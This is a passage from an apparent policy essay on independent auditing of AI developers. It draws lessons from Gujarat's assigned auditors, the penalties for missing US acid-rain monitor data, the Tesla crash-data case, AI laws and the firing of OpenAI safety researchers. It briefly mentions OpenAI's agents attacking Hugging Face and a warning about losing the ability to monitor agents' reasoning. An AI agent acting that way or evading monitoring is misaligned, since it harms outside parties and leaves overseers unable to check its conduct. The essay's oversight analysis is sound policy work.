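Random assignment would be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was fairly standard. Very few organisations can investigate a frontier AI developer, and each needs time to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning a client's business is expensive, as in financial auditing, a regulator might assign an auditor for several years at a time. That seems better suited to AI than assigning a new auditor every year.

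The experiment also does almost nothing to solve the problem of missing records. Gujarat's auditors could measure emissions at the chimney, so an honest auditor was enough to get an accurate reading. An AI evaluator has to rely on what the company stored, and even an honest one with OpenAI's first 285 transcripts would have missed most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Making gaps expensive

A regulator can give companies a reason to keep complete records by assuming the worst about missing data. The US acid-rain programme does this with power plants, which continuously measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys and must surrender one allowance for every ton they emit. When a monitor fails, the operator must fill the gap with a substitute emissions value, which gets higher as more of the record is missing.

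The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* bases the value substituted for missing readings on the length of the outage and the monitor's availability, which is roughly the share of operating hours with valid readings. In an invented example, a plant's monitor fails for 30 hours. The readings just before and after the outage are 100 and 110 parts per million (ppm). In the previous 720 hours of valid readings, 10% were above 180 ppm, 5% were above 220 ppm, and the highest was 400 ppm. The plant could theoretically emit at most 1,000 ppm. At 100 ppm, it emits one ton an hour.

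| Monitor availability | Substitute value | Tons the plant must report for the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 180 ppm | 54 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 220 ppm | 66 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 400 ppm | 120 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 ppm | 300 |

If the plant actually emitted 105 ppm throughout, it released 31.5 tons. An operator with a well-kept monitor pays for 54 tons, and one with a very poor record pays for 300. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations explains that operators can avoid the substitute values by installing a certified backup monitor, so the penalty also encourages them to keep a second set of readings. But the operator also owns the backup, so it would not satisfy an auditor who suspected the operator of cheating.

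This is much stricter than the rule for the outdoor air monitors in Mu and colleagues' study, under which agencies could ignore up to a quarter of the scheduled readings. But if availability is at least 95% and the outage lasts no more than 24 hours, the operator uses the average of the readings just before and after it, which is 105 ppm in the example. An operator who switched off the monitor for 20 hours while emitting 900 ppm would release 180 tons and report 21.

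At 95% availability, a plant that runs all year can miss 438 hours, so an operator could repeat the trick many times. The hidden peaks would also be missing from the 720 hours used to calculate later substitute values, which would lower those values too. The rule therefore discourages neglect and long outages but does little to discourage a brief, well-timed one. A better rule for AI logs would also use an unfavourable value for short gaps, at least when they coincide with a security alert.

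A regulator could apply the same idea to evaluations by counting every missing transcript as a failure. If a developer ran 10,000 tests, found harmful behaviour in two and lost 150 transcripts, its reported failure rate would rise from 0.02% to 1.52%. The developer would have a strong reason to fix a harness that dropped replies. The regulator could similarly count chip-hours not accounted for in the records towards a limit on training.

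Such a penalty would sometimes punish companies for bad luck. Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" fairly describes the evidence after a storage failure, but a regulator still has to decide who bears the consequences of that uncertainty. It makes sense for the company to bear them, because it chooses how much to spend on backups. The penalty should start small, as it does for power plants, so that one failed disk doesn't ruin a careful developer.

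These penalties work only if the regulator can tell that records are missing. An hour missing from a power plant's annual data is obvious, but a developer that ran 10,000 tests and failed to record 500 would report 9,500 and owe nothing, unless an independent gateway had counted the model calls.

### Crash data that Tesla said it did not have

Courts can order a company to produce records, but the order may achieve little if the company says it can't find them. On 25 April 2019, a Model S using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while the driver reached for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

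Within moments of a fatal crash, a Tesla sent the company a "collision snapshot", which included what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed that the data had arrived, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the victims' lawyers then spent years trying to obtain the data, which Tesla said it didn't have.

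In 2024, the lawyers recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer, but a hacker working with the lawyers objected because that could trigger updates that would overwrite the evidence. He worked from a copy of its memory instead, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

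The snapshot should not have been especially hard to find. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla said it could search for such data by the identifier of either the car's Autopilot computer or the trip.

Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" and had no reason to hide data that helped its case by showing that an attentive driver could have reacted. The victims' lawyers said too much had gone wrong for the failure to produce the data to be an accident. A Tesla engineer had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database on purpose. Tesla had also withdrawn a technician's sworn statement that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, after finding evidence that contradicted it. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional,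 but ordered the company to repay what the victims' side had spent recovering it.

The data mattered to the dispute about Autopilot. They showed that the car had detected a pedestrian from about 116 feet away, or about 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. It is impossible to tell how much of that was a penalty for the missing data. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the trial included suggestions that Tesla had deleted data, but the jury also heard that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla has called the dispute over the data irrelevant. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn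 the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and in November Tesla was still asking an appeals court to overturn it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The victims' lawyers succeeded because the police had the wreck. Its hardware was outside Tesla's control and still held a copy of the data, along with a receipt showing that Tesla had received the original. Without those, a judge would have had only Tesla's word that its search had been thorough. An AI incident rarely leaves a physical object for the police to keep, so the nearest equivalent would be an anchor for each transcript that the company saves. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and that he couldn't recover it from a crash today.

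### What AI law reaches

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to keep AI logs. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty has been postponed and is not yet in force. According to Zhao, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

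Once the duty applies, national authorities can ask for the logs. But a company could satisfy Article 12 with a log from its own harness. The duty also largely doesn't apply to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are more useful to an auditor. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Of the measures discussed here, this is the closest to Gujarat's assigned auditors. A developer that gives incomplete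 or misleading answers, or refuses access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, a fine of 3% would be €900 million. But a company calculating whether to risk an omission would also consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is 1%, the expected fine is only €9 million. An outside record that raised the chance to 50% would raise the expected fine to €450 million without any change in the law.

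New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on large developers to report on themselves. They must publish their safety plans and tell the state about a serious safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. The 72-hour deadline also doesn't start until the company knows about the incident, and OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

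Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Developers could have chosen which approved body to apply to, which would have given the bodies a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but Gujarat already certified its auditors and could revoke their certification, and they still filed false reports.

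The White House accord of September 2026 promises independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary. Reuters reports that it is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

| Measure | Does it reach raw records? | Who picks the outside assessor? | What does a missing record cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duty applies | Many systems need none; otherwise usually the company | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if the company breaks its logging duties |
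| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, if the Commission needs them to check compliance | The Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for incomplete answers or refused access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the company's own reports | The Act relies on reports, not an appointed auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to report |
| California's SB 813, as first proposed | Depends on the certifying body | The company, from an approved list | Possible loss of certification |
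| California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | It regulates auditors, not access | The company | No specific charge for gaps |
| White House accord | Not specified | The company | Nothing that a court could enforce |

None of these measures has an equivalent of the acid-rain programme's substitute values. A regulator generally has to show that a company broke a duty before fining it, which is difficult when the evidence is missing. A rule that automatically counted a missing record against the company would avoid that problem.

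### Employees as witnesses

An auditor can also learn a lot from employees. An outsider could have learned more from one conversation with any of the staff who responded to OpenAI's alert on 27 June than from a sample of several hundred transcripts. Employees are less useful when nobody has noticed the problem, as with Anthropic's incidents in April.

The law gives some protection to employees who report problems. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large AI developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The EU's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. But SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives them confidential material may take a considerable risk. More than 200 researchers have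 signed the evaluators' open letter on embedded evaluation, which Reuters says also asks for protection from retaliation.

A dispute at OpenAI soon showed how unclear the boundaries are. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

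Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

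OpenAI said an internal investigation found that all three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

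These accounts can't be reconciled without evidence that neither side has published. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not describing what they did. But OpenAI has given outsiders no way to check its explanation, and the researchers say they received no details either. According to thezvi, most outside commentators believed the researchers, though these commentators had no more evidence than anyone else. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear, although the agreement was narrower than METR had proposed.

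Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made OpenAI's staff more cautious around evaluators. If three people know about an unlogged incident and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has a 66% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 27%.

Developers could reduce that fear without giving up their secrets. Each agreement with an evaluator should state in writing what employees may discuss and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The company should not punish employees who stay within those terms. If it later dismisses someone who worked with the evaluator, it should give that person written reasons and let the evaluator report that the dismissal took place.
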